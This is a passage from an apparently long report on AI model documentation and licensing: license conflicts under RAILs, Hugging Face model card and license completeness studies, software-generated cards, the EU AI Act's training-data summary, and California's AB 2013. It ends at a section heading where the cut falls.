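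Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% (128,568) had conflicting licenses. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a project with a permissive license used a model with a restrictive license written for machine learning, the category that includes RAILs. Only 0.4% of projects using models with machine learning licenses kept a license of the same kind.

The figure depends heavily on the compatibility table. With two older tables, which weren't designed for machine learning licenses, the rate was 1.1% or 3.2%. If we leave the machine-learning-to-permissive conflicts out of the count, Jewitt and colleagues' own rate falls to about 5%:

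(128,568 − 109,214) ÷ 362,424 ≈ 5.3%

So most of the result depends on the judgment that a project must include the model's license terms even if its own code is under a different license. This is reasonable for a project that distributes the model, but many GitHub projects probably contain only a few lines of code that fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the user can read the original license. Putting an MIT license on those lines doesn't necessarily relicense the model, and BigScience put BLOOM's own source code under Apache 2.0. The audit shows that downstream projects seldom include the restrictions in their license files, but it can't show how many of these projects broke a license or whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

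The audit also has smaller limits. It gives a wrong result when a license tag on Hugging Face is wrong, and it covers only popular models and public Python code. Jewitt and colleagues also note that a stricter legal reading might find more conflicts.

Their figures for the earlier step, from datasets to models, are more relevant to the problems with search encoders. At that step, 17.5% of links were in conflict, and in nearly a fifth of those conflicts, a model with a permissive license was trained on noncommercial data, as BGE-M3 was on MS MARCO.

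### How common these licenses are

McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licenses at the end of 2023. Jewitt and colleagues found that 114,797 models on Hugging Face had machine learning licenses by April 2025, or 19.0% of the models with a recorded license and about 7% of all models. Many of the 114,797 are presumably adaptations of a few popular models and had to keep the original terms. The two counts use different categories, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

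There seems to be no public case of a licensor enforcing a RAIL's use restrictions. Licensors may have sent private warnings that went unreported, but no court has yet interpreted BLOOM's clauses.

Encoder developers have mostly not used RAILs. Most of the encoders in the earlier sections have permissive licenses, and no widely used general-purpose encoder appears to have a RAIL. The RAIL Initiative's list of available licenses includes one from SIL International for language models in indigenous languages, which is meant to prevent uses that might harm indigenous communities. This license could be used for encoders as easily as for decoders.

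The nearest example is SGPT-BLOOM-7.1B-msmarco, one of BigScience's own embedding models. Le Scao and colleagues trained a smaller BLOOM model to produce vectors for search, so the result is a derivative and the 13 restrictions apply to it. As its name indicates, the training pairs came from MS MARCO, so a company that wanted to use the model would have to consider both BigScience's list of forbidden uses and Microsoft's noncommercial terms.

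## Hugging Face: how complete model cards and license records are

A license condition or a warning is useful only if it reaches the person who downloads the model. Nearly all the encoders in the earlier sections are on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million public models in 2026. Every model there can have a card and a license label, and most of the popular ones now have both. But many of the cards don't mention the training data, and few models with a permissive label include the license text.

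### The card as a file

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds its files. The model card is one of these files, README.md, and the site displays it as the model's main page. It begins with a block of labeled fields that software can read, and the rest is free text. For Heron, the university lab's encoder from the first section, the block might look like this:

```
license: apache-2.0
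datasets:
  - heron-lab/web-pages
  - heron-lab/questions-and-answers
```

If the lab had started from someone else's encoder, it would name that model in another field, `base_model`. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines*, a third-party summary, Hugging Face shows each model's license publicly and lets visitors filter models by license. Developers with a custom license enter "other" and add a name and a link. A recruitment firm that filtered for Apache 2.0 would find Heron, but it would have to open the page for the question-and-answer dataset to learn that the data is for noncommercial use only.

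The template for dataset cards came first. McMillan-Major and colleagues listed the people it would affect, including those whose language is in the data. They then wrote a trial card for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and revised the template after comments from Hugging Face staff and SNLI's creators. The revisions included a new section on personal information. Because the person uploading a dataset might not have created it, the team let anyone edit the cards and marked empty sections "More Information Needed" to invite contributions, which BookCorpus's page eventually received.

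Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card paper, updated the model card template in 2022. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* describes how they reviewed other documentation tools and studied how people used cards. They also released an annotated version of the template and an online form for people who don't program. The *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyze the model's effects on society. One person may take several roles, and a student who uploads a fine-tuned encoder presumably takes all three.

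### What 32,111 cards contained

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, though the paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card included.

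| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Of all cards, 74.3% had a training section, but much of what developers wrote there concerned settings such as the batch size. Only 32.7% of these sections, or about 24% of all cards (0.743 × 0.327), discussed the training data, and a sentence about converting text to lowercase could count as discussing it. Warnings against misuse were rarer, appearing in 8.1% of the sections on uses. In Hugging Face's own user study, people found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write, which may explain some of this.

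Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards affect downloads, using 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took around 40 minutes each. The team uploaded them in two batches a week apart in November 2022. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

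| | Models | Change in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

In the first batch, downloads rose no more than they did for the comparison models, which gained 2.4%, but in the second they rose significantly more. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. However, the holiday fell on November 24, within both batches' follow-up periods, and would have affected the comparison models too. The two batches' intervals don't overlap, so something other than the cards probably influenced at least one batch. The experiment gives weak evidence that cards increase downloads. It didn't test whether they serve their purpose of helping people choose suitable models and use them carefully.

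### Newer counts

*Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that just over 31% of models lacked a card in March 2025, down from 57% in Liang and colleagues' count.

The share of models with a license or named training data depends heavily on which models researchers count. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked the dataset field of every model on Hugging Face in August 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered models with more than 100 downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

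| Source | Models | License given | Training datasets named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues, cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | 32% | 14% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1,922,385 | – | 7.1% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | 73.1% | 39.4% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 | 85.0% | – |

The figures for the whole site are low partly because they include experiments and class exercises that nobody else was meant to use. Models that people do download now usually have a license, but most still don't name their training data in a form that software can find. Chae and colleagues also found that 99.6% of the 500 models they studied had a card, while only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

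More popular models generally have better cards, but this relationship seems to disappear among the most popular ones. Among the top 500, Chae and colleagues found almost no connection between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card. The developer mattered more, and Meta and Google used many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting keywords is a crude measure of a card's quality, though, since a developer can mention "harmful content" without testing for it.

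Downloads have shifted toward models with less disclosure. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had people record the details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. The share going to models with no documented license rose from 17.3% to 31.2%.

Over the same period, text encoders fell from about three quarters of downloads to a third. Some of the decline in disclosure may therefore come from people switching to image and text generators, whose developers had always disclosed less. Encoder developers can be secretive too, as ModernBERT's were, but we can't tell from these figures how common that has become.

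### Permissive labels without the license

Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether repositories contain the licenses that their labels refer to. They looked for the full license text and a copyright notice, such as "Copyright 2024 Organization Name". They call a permissive label without this documentation "permissive washing". An earlier audit of license drift, by some of the same researchers, had compared licenses from one stage to the next.

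They first built chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model.

| Selection step | What remained |
|---|---|
| All models on Hugging Face on August 8, 2025 | 1,922,385 models |
| Keep models with at least one like | 148,729 models |
| Add the models these were built from | 152,246 models |
| Keep those with named training datasets, their own or an ancestor's | 39,942 models and 10,193 datasets |
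| Keep those that Python code loads in a GitHub project with at least one star | 124,278 chains, with 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications |
| Keep chains labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause throughout | 28,724 chains, with 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications |

The main results come from the last row. The license text was missing from 96.5% of the permissively labeled datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. The software looked only in files with likely names, such as LICENSE and README. When checked against full scans of 1,089 repositories, this method found at least some of the licenses in 93.6%, so missed files can't explain such a large gap.

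The developers of these models also named their datasets, which most developers don't do. Developers who are careful about one kind of record may be careful about others, in which case records on the rest of the site would be worse. Jewitt and colleagues don't speculate about this.

Large organizations' records were no more complete. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations, seven included both the license text and a copyright notice, and none of IBM's 13 Granite entries included either. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 of the applications depend on, has an Apache 2.0 label but no license text. BERT's repository includes the license text but doesn't name a copyright holder.

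The design of the two sites probably explains much of the difference between models and applications. On GitHub, programmers are used to putting a LICENSE file beside their code. On Hugging Face, the site displays a license once a developer fills in one field of the card, so the licensing looks complete.

Jewitt and colleagues next checked whether people who build on a dataset or model keep its notice. They found 58 links to models from the few datasets that had both the license text and a notice. The model included the dataset's notice in 16 of these links (about 28%), but the sample is so small that a few more models could change the percentage noticeably. Applications included the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%), which is a more reliable figure because the sample is larger.

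But a missing notice doesn't always mean that someone broke a license. A trained model normally doesn't contain a copy of the dataset, and an application may fetch a model from Hugging Face without redistributing it. Jewitt and colleagues searched for the notice's exact wording, so they would miss a model card that credited the dataset in other words.

### Is the label enough?

Permissive licenses require anyone who passes on the work to include the license text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the text contains both the permission and its conditions, so a license label without the text leaves the scope of the permission unclear. Users also can't pass on a notice they never received. If their use then falls outside the license, ordinary copyright applies, and they need the owner's permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court treated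 the conditions of an open-source license as enforceable under copyright law. Jewitt and colleagues note that they are not lawyers and describe this as a risk.

There is a good case that a clear label is enough. "Apache-2.0" refers to one well-known document that anyone can find and include. A developer who chose that label would have trouble persuading a court that it granted nothing, or that a user should have passed along a notice the developer left out. *Jacobsen* differs because it concerned someone who removed notices that the owner had supplied.

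Chae and colleagues argue for licenses designed for AI models, but two of their points support this side. Open-source licenses are public grants, which users don't have to sign or accept. And copyright may not protect a model's weights, because it requires a human author. In that case nobody would need a copyright license to use the weights, with or without the license text.

The license label seems adequate when the person who applied it clearly owns the model, but it is much weaker when someone else uploaded the files. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mainly repackage other people's models received more than a fifth of the downloads of models released in the past year. The labels on those repackaged models are secondhand, and users need to know who owns a model to confirm its label. The missing copyright notices are therefore a bigger problem than the missing license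 texts, which are the same everywhere. Developers could supply both in one short file.

### Cards written by software

Writing cards for the roughly 600,000 models without one in 2025 would have taken about 200 years of full-time work, at 40 minutes per card. Most of those models don't need a card, but the estimate shows why people want to automate the job. In 2022, Ozoani and colleagues already listed seven tools for generating cards. By then, 542 of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact had got it from Hugging Face's training tools, which measured the emissions and filled in the section automatically.

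A program can measure emissions more reliably than most developers could estimate them. Describing where a corpus came from is harder, because the program has to find the information in documents that people wrote. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested how well language models do this. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Several language models used all three to write a reference card. The models under test saw only the paper and had to produce a card from it. One of the scores was

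completeness = fields filled in on both cards ÷ fields filled in on the reference card

| Model under test | Completeness, model cards | Faithfulness to the source (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 78.6% | 4.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.4% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21.6% | 4.32 |

Even the best model left out about 21% of the fields, and about 30% for dataset cards. GPT-5 Mini wrote little, but what it wrote was mostly faithful. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best model all three documents, its scores hardly improved, so the main difficulty was finding and using the information. The models did worst on ethical considerations and maintenance, which papers say little about.

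The top-scoring model's results may be inflated, because Zhang and colleagues also used that model to find the evidence for the reference cards. Other language models judged faithfulness. Two people reviewed a sample of the reference cards and gave them average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5. All the tested models date from 2025, and current ones would probably omit less.

A better generator couldn't describe data that the developer has kept secret. Given ModernBERT's paper, even a perfect generator would produce the same two sentences on the training text and leave the same seven lines blank. A worse one might invent plausible sources for those lines, which would be more harmful than leaving them empty.

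Gebru and colleagues object to automation because they want creators to stop and think as they write, and this objection would apply even to a tool that filled in every answer correctly. McMillan-Major and colleagues similarly chose free text for their template to encourage reflection. If software writes the answers afterwards, the document may look the same, but nobody will have reconsidered a blocklist or wondered whether to ask for consent.

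This objection is persuasive for new datasets and models but weaker for old ones, whose creators made their decisions long ago and may never write any documentation. Hugging Face staff wrote BERT's card two years after the model's release, so writing it couldn't have prompted Google to reflect on its choice of books. For such models, a generated draft that someone checks is better than no card. Zhang and colleagues also recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review. For a new model, software could fill in the measurements and leave the questions about reasons, consent and unsuitable uses to the developer.

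### Records for machines

Several standards organize the information in model cards so that software can check it. A company that uses 200 models can't reread every card whenever a license changes. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components with their licenses and origins. Both now cover AI models and datasets. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes datasets and has an extension for responsible AI. According to Rubinlake's *Model Cards and Datasheets*, Croissant is available for datasets on Hugging Face and two other sites.

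With records like these, the company could check all its models for a noncommercial dataset, or trace a search model back through the encoders it was built on. This could reveal cases like IBM's small multilingual Granite model, which inherited BookCorpus from an earlier model's weights, but only if every developer in the chain had filled in the fields.

Erfan and colleagues used a public tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 Hugging Face models and scored each record for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Every record had the fields the format requires, such as a serial number and a version, but only 16.7% listed technical limitations and 13.5% linked to a paper. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

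Some of these gaps come from the tool. It found no intended use for any of the models, although BERT's card has a section on intended uses. It also classed 82,591 models as text generators and only 1,266 as text classifiers, which is surprising because text classification is one of the largest categories on the site. Perhaps the tool used text generation as a default. If so, the records for many encoders now list the wrong kind of model.

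Even a tool that worked perfectly would copy the developer's mistakes. It would take the MIT label from the page for Ettin's third-phase data and miss the share-alike license on the Wikipedia articles in that data. It would record Apache 2.0 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 without flagging that the license text is missing, unless it had been set up to check for it. A tidy record may also discourage people from checking, because a required field that has been filled in looks verified. Erfan and colleagues advise users to inspect the individual fields before relying on a record. It would also help if each entry gave the source of its value, so that a lawyer could tell a license file signed by the owner from a label that someone else chose from a menu.

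## The EU public summary: what it asks, who has published and whether encoders are covered

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. But the requirement mainly applies to large models that generate text, images or video, and it almost certainly doesn't cover encoders like ModernBERT.

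### What providers have to publish

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, which according to its preamble should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a form for meeting this requirement. The Commission published it on July 24, 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. It expects readers of the summaries to include rights holders, people whose personal data is in the training text, researchers, and companies that build on a model and want to know how diverse its data was.

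The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not the documents that a model looks up while answering a question.

| Part of the form | What the provider must publish | What it may keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model, any general-purpose model it modified, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date, and the amount of data in one of three ranges | Exact amounts and the mixture |
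| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one and a link; a general description of the rest | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed private data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it and what it contains |
| Other private data | Names of the main datasets, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't publicly known |
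| Scraped data | The crawlers and how they behave, collection dates, kinds of website, and the most important domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | The models that wrote it | The data itself |
| Other sources | A description in prose | Details |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Other filtering, such as selection for quality |

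The entries on modified models and synthetic data cover two facts that are easy to leave out of a model card. The last row is less helpful because a provider could apparently omit a blocklist like C4's, which targeted offensive words rather than illegal content. Providers also don't have to give each dataset's license, so the summary for a model trained on MS MARCO might not mention that Microsoft limits the dataset to noncommercial research.

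### Which datasets and websites get named

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. BookCorpus supplied about a quarter of BERT's training text, so Google would have had to name it under this rule. But a developer who trains on 2 trillion tokens from public datasets has to name only those with more than 60 billion tokens, and BookCorpus has about 1 billion words. As training sets grow, providers can describe a collection of novels with copyright notices in them in general terms, without naming it.

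The Commission defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection. So if Ettin's developers had to fill in the form, they could name and link to Dolma without mentioning that they had used its 80 billion tokens of Reddit posts. A reader would have to follow the link to find this out.

For web pages, the provider's duties depend on who collected them. A provider that runs its own crawler, or hires someone to run one, must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In a crawl with as many domains as C4, about 15.7 million, the difference is large:

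- a large company: 15.7 million × 10% ≈ 1.57 million domains
- a small company: 1,000 domains, since 5% would be about 785,000

The 5% option produces the shorter list only for crawls of fewer than 20,000 domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The form also takes only the main part of a web address, so Google's patent site, the largest source in C4, would appear as google.com, and a blog on a shared hosting service might appear only under the service's name.

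A provider that uses Common Crawl's archive doesn't have to list any domains, because the archive counts as a public dataset. C4 came from Common Crawl, so Google could have named only the April 2019 snapshot. It is odd that a company that crawled the same pages itself would have to disclose much more, particularly since the website owners have the same interest in both cases.

The Commission recommends that providers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on a site whose domain isn't on the list.

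### Secrecy, open source and deadlines

The Commission says it designed the form to protect trade secrets, especially exactly how providers select data and train on it. Providers therefore don't disclose their data mixture. They report the amount of text only as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. BERT's 3.3 billion words and ModernBERT's 2 trillion tokens fall in the same range, though ModernBERT's figure is about 600 times BERT's.

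Licensed data gets the most protection from disclosure because, the Commission reasons, the rights holders are parties to the license and already know about it. That is true of a newspaper that signed its own contract, but less so of an author whose publisher or collecting society signed one, since the author may not know which developers got the text.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a model openly are exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing separate documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The license must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model without payment, which might exclude BLOOM because its license forbids some uses. The exemption doesn't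 cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who qualify must still publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The deadlines depend on when a model reached the EU market:

- August 2, 2025: the duty began for newly released models.
- August 2, 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers began.
- August 2, 2027: providers of models released before August 2025 must have published their summaries.

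Providers of older models may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and explain them. This is a sensible way to handle documentation debt like BookCorpus's, though a provider could also use it as an excuse to omit information. Anyone who keeps training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. The summary belongs on the provider's website and everywhere the provider distributes the model, which would include Hugging Face.

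The fine for failing to comply can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

### Are encoders covered?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of system. This could describe a good deal of software, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model normally counts if it meets both of these conditions:

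- its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text

We can estimate the operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the larger ModernBERT, this gives

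6 × 395 million × 2 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

This is about one twenty-first of the threshold. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another, but not enough to make up the difference. To reach 10²³ operations, the developers would have had to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or a model with more than 8 billion parameters on the same data. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations, according to the law firm Freshfields, and ModernBERT would have been under that too. The Commission raised the threshold because the models under 10²³ in its examples were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

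An encoder also fails the second condition, because it outputs numbers. BERT can generate sentences by filling in blanks repeatedly, as Lehman and colleagues had it do, but the results are poor. The Commission's example of a model that is out of scope is a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which can't generate any of the listed kinds of output. By the same reasoning, an encoder would stay outside the criterion however large it became. Ettin's decoder with 1 billion parameters is also outside it, because although it generates text, its training took only about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

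A model that meets the criterion still doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A model also counts, "exceptionally", if it is general enough despite not meeting the criterion.

Encoders seem unlikely to qualify as such an exception. They are easy to build into other systems, and developers in almost every field use them, but a newly pretrained encoder needs further training for most tasks, and each adapted version usually does only one. The case is stronger for an embedding model, which can search, group and compare texts on any subject as soon as it is downloaded. But these tasks are closely related, and the Commission includes language generators because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Act's preamble also refers to models with at least a billion parameters, more than most encoders have. However, the guidelines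 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that number, they use a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A modifier who becomes a provider has to describe only the data used for the modification.

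This matters for search models built on decoders, like NV-Embed-v2, because the original decoder may well be covered. If the original has 7 billion parameters and only just meets the threshold, a company would have to train it on about 790 billion more tokens before owing a summary. Turning a decoder into a search model normally takes far fewer. The finished search model also produces vectors instead of text, so it would probably fail the second condition too. The test doesn't apply to BioClinical ModernBERT, because the encoder its developers started from wasn't a general-purpose model.

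An encoder's developer therefore doesn't have to publish a training summary under the Act. Copyright and data protection law still apply to the training text, and the Act has other rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027. A recruitment firm using Heron to rank applicants would then have duties under the Act, but the university lab that trained Heron still wouldn't have to publish a summary.

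Developers of encoders could fill in the form anyway. They would have to name only a few datasets, but even that would be more than ModernBERT's developers disclosed. Public buyers might encourage this, as some already compare providers' openness. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 language models for the German public sector, and provider transparency is one of its criteria.

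### Five documents from January 2026

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the published summaries they could find. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They then used an index of open-source models to look for others, so their sample leans toward developers who already favor openness.

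They found four summaries, along with a Microsoft file for Phi-4 that resembled the form. The file was titled "Data Summary" and contained no statement that Microsoft meant it to satisfy the AI Act. In the abstract, they count all five as public summaries and date the search to January 12, but in the body of the paper they date it to January 20.

To grade the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form into 242 metrics, each of which checks one small thing. The provider's name and its contact details, for example, are separate metrics. The scoring has several steps:

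- An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable.
- The evaluator multiplies this by a weight for the importance of the question.
- For each section, the metrics are averaged within six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.
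- The overall scores are the averages of the section scores.

Questions that don't apply to a model don't count against it. Optional ones do, to reward providers who go beyond the minimum.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
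| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The overall scores don't match the section scores in the same paper. Averaging the eight transparency scores gives 95.2% for Apertus and 34.5% for Phi-4. Using these averages would keep the five models in the same order on transparency, but averaging the usefulness scores would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, by 83.5% to 69.8%. Perhaps Blankvoort and colleagues applied their weights at a later step than they describe. The scores are good enough to separate Phi-4 from the other four models, but small differences among those four don't mean much. One person did the scoring and a second checked it, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently.

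The reasons for the scores are more informative. Apertus's developers filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. SmolLM3's summary left out a field on synthetic data and gave the answer under the next question, and the web page was hard to save. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, lost points for referring readers to research papers instead of describing its public datasets in the summary. The Phi-4 file had no section on user data. Microsoft answered a question about whether the training used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

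Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. The model's low score therefore isn't evidence that Microsoft broke the law.

A summary can also score highly while telling the public very little. Bria AI reports that it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little more than answering yes and naming the type of content. It got full marks for its private data by doing this, although a photographer couldn't learn from the summary whose pictures Bria AI had used. Outsiders can also grade how clear an answer is, but they would need access to the data to check whether it is true.

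There is another gap in the documentation of Bielik, whose developers fine-tuned a Mistral model and so had to describe only the text they added. Mistral's own summary should describe the rest of the training data, but Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't find one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before the enforcement powers began, the largest companies mostly published a few general lines about their data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* cites Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories such as synthetic data and data Google acquires or generates in its business. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether such disclosures complied.

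The AI Office took its first formal step on August 24, 2026, when it sent providers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some of the companies hadn't published the training data form, but she didn't name them.

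Companies must answer such a request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a writer who can't find a model's summary can report it there.

It is hard to tell how much this has changed. Euractiv wrote in late August that many developers had given only cursory information or none. There seems to be no later count like Blankvoort and colleagues', no report of a large provider publishing a complete summary since the requests went out, and no fine for a missing summary as of early December. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which may well have been more urgent.

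The form appears to be unchanged. The European Commission had said it might review the form before enforcement began, but the version on its website is from July 2025.

### Is the summary too coarse?

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the structure of the form, which resembles the think tank's own proposal, but criticizes the Commission for replacing exact figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. Rights holders' more basic complaint is that they can't tell from a summary whether a developer used their work.

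In a current case, the Hungarian press publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's answers and the training of the models behind it. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. One reason was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the other was that the publishers' right at issue covers online uses of articles, which don't include training. The opinion isn't binding, but it shows the difficulty for a publisher that has no evidence of what a model was trained on.

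A list of domains could have helped Like Company if it included the publisher's websites. The publisher would have learned almost nothing from their absence, because they might have been used but fallen outside the top 10%. Small publishers are the most likely to be in this position and the least able to find out in other ways whether their sites were used.

Providers argue that their training data is a trade secret. The Reuters article *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called this data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The argument is strong for the exact mixture, because developers run expensive experiments to find good proportions and a competitor could copy the result for nothing. It is weaker for the names of websites, whose owners can often see the crawler's visits in their own server logs. Some companies presumably also want to avoid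 giving evidence to people who might sue them, which is a separate concern from protecting trade secrets.

The burden of filling in the form doesn't seem a good reason for large companies to publish nothing. A crawler already records the domains it visits, and the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash have both completed the form. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also compares them with well-funded labs. Burden is a better argument for old models with poor records, for which the Commission already allows gaps.

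The Commission could require providers to name every public dataset, not only those above 3%, without revealing the proportions in anyone's mixture. It could also make the voluntary service for rights holders compulsory, so that a publisher could enter a domain and find out whether it was used. Such a lookup would help a small publisher more than a list of 1.57 million domains, and would give competitors less to study. BigScience went further by letting anyone search the text of ROOTS, including the parts it couldn't distribute.

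More detail about sources wouldn't explain the choices behind a dataset. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the practices and reasons that shape AI systems stay hidden under both the EU rules and California's law, which lists twelve topics. An audit like Dodge and colleagues' study of C4's blocklist needs both the filtering rule and the text, but a provider can complete the EU form without disclosing either.

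## California's training data law: what developers disclose and the xAI challenge

California's training data law, AB 2013, has no size threshold, so it covers many developers that the EU's rules leave out. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system has had to publish a summary of the data used to train it. OpenAI's summary is about 250 words and doesn't name any datasets. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law three days before it took effect, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

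### Who has to publish a summary

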